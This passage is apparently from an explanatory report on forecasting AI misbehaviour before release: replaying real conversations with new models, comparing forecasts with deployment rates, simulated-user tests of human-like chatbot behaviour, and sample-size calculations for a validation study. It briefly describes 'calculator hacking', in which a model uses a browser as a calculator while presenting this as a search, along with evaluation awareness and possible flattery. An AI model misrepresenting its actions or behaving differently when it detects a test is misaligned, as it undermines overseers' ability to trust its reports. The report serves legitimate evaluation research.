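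It also produces forecasts that OpenAI can check after release. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misconduct, then applied the same graders to real use. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations in total.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The factor doesn't show whether forecasts were usually too high or too low. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most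 of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The forecasts more reliably predicted whether a new model would do better or worse than the last one, which amounts to rank agreement between two models. In 13 comparisons where the real rate of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so 7 times, about as often as guessing. OpenAI built those prompts from cases that its models had handled badly, and says that error rates on them don't represent average use.

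Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was a much stronger baseline. Replay came closer than this baseline to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but it wasn't more accurate on average. It did better where behaviour changed a lot, and those are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.12% versus 5.38%). Li and colleagues are more cautious about replay. After they regenerated the last nine messages, the style of the model that wrote the original assistant replies still affected realism scores. A new model in a replay has to continue from its predecessor's replies, which could affect how it behaves.

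The method also tests only one reply. The user never reacts to what the new model wrote, so replay can't show whether the model would give in to a user who argued, or become more flattering over an hour of conversation. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns, but those experiments were preliminary. Their sample left out business customers and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their conversations.

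Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of private ones. When Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the replies to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing a model.

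System cards now include several of these kinds of evidence. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports an automated audit and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also covers both, in separate sections.

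A developer with audit scores and monitoring rates for ten models could check whether the models rank in the same order on both, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Petri. Subtracting an audit score from a monitoring rate would be meaningless, because the score depends largely on the choice of seeds.

### A simulated-user test checked with 1,101 people

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulated-user test with people's reactions. The test covered 14 behaviours that may lead users to see a chatbot as human, such as expressing empathy, claiming a childhood or saying "I". Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four 2024 models. Three models labelled the replies for 13 of the behaviours, and the researchers counted first-person pronouns directly.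 One of the labelling models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the four being tested.

All four models had similar profiles, with a lot of relationship-building. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening turn in at least half of the conversations that contained them. Human-like behaviour in one reply also made more of it likely in the next. A single-question test would have missed much of this, but the pattern also means the results could depend on how the simulated user responds.

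To check the test, the researchers wrote two system prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one that encouraged human-like behaviour and one that discouraged it. The simulated-user test confirmed that the two versions differed. Then 1,101 people each talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, they rated the more human-like version 4.0 on average and the other 3.25. The reported effect size means that a random participant who used the more human-like version would give a higher rating than one who used the other about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The wording of participants' written descriptions was typically four times as likely to treat the more human-like chatbot as a human as to treat it as a thing, compared with three times as likely for the other version.

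This is good evidence that a change in instructions can shift simulated-user test results and real people's impressions in the same direction. It doesn't show that the model behaves the same way equally often with simulated users and real people, because the researchers compared its behaviour with simulated users to real people's opinions of it. They didn't report how often Gemini showed each behaviour with the 1,101 participants. Their classifiers can label any conversation, so an obvious next step would be to count these behaviours in the participants' transcripts.

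The study also provides little evidence about rank agreement, because participants met two deliberately different versions of one model, which are much easier to tell apart than the four similar models that the test had profiled. Crowdworkers rated the simulated user as more human-like than the chatbots (4.46 against 3.47). But a simulated user can sound human to a reader without writing what users write, as the overly cooperative customers in the τ-bench studies showed.

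Later studies with people tested newer models but measured different behaviours. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's success in customer service, and Williams and colleagues measured misconduct in models up to GPT-5.4. Neither result shows whether a 2026 model is as warm or as human-like with people as it is with a simulated user.

### A test of carry-over

A direct test would put many models through the same scenarios with three kinds of partner. In the parcel example, a recruited person would play the customer in some conversations, and a language model would do so in others without revealing that it is an AI. In the rest, the same language model would say at the start that it is an AI agent acting for the customer. All three partners would get the same brief, and the tested model would have the same instructions and tools each time.

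Comparing the results for the declared and undeclared AI would show the effect of the declaration, and comparing the undeclared AI with the person would show how well the simulation stands in for people. After each conversation, the researchers could ask a fresh copy of the tested model whether the customer was a person and, separately, whether the conversation was a test. They would also need to check the grading model against human judgements for each kind of partner, in case the grader misses more lies with one kind than another.

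The number of conversations depends on the rates. Let *p*₁ be the rate of a behaviour with simulated people and *p*₂ the rate with real ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the rates are 50% and 60%, this gives:

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

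So each model needs about 385 conversations with each kind of partner. If the rates are 10% and 20%, about 196 are enough. At the higher figure, ten models would need 3,850 conversations with people, or 963 participants if each talked once to four different models. That is fewer people than Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. The conversations should cover many scenarios, because 385 versions of the parcel story would mostly measure how models handle lost parcels.

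Researchers would need an equivalence test to show that two rates are within 10 percentage points of each other, because failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the rates are close. If both rates were really 50%, the test would take about 430 conversations per condition, and more to limit false alarms across all ten models.

Checking whether models rank in the same order with simulated and real people requires more models rather than more conversations per model. If ten models gave a rank correlation of 0.8 between the two settings, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.95. With 30 models, the range would narrow to roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Testing 30 models with 100 human conversations each would take only 3,000 conversations, fewer than the ten-model test. Each rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which is tolerable if the models differ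 widely. The models should also come from many developers, because 30 closely related models would provide much less independent evidence.

This design works only for fairly common behaviours. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 conversations per condition for each model, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was rarer than that. For such behaviours, replaying real conversations is more practical, even though the person can't respond to what the model says.
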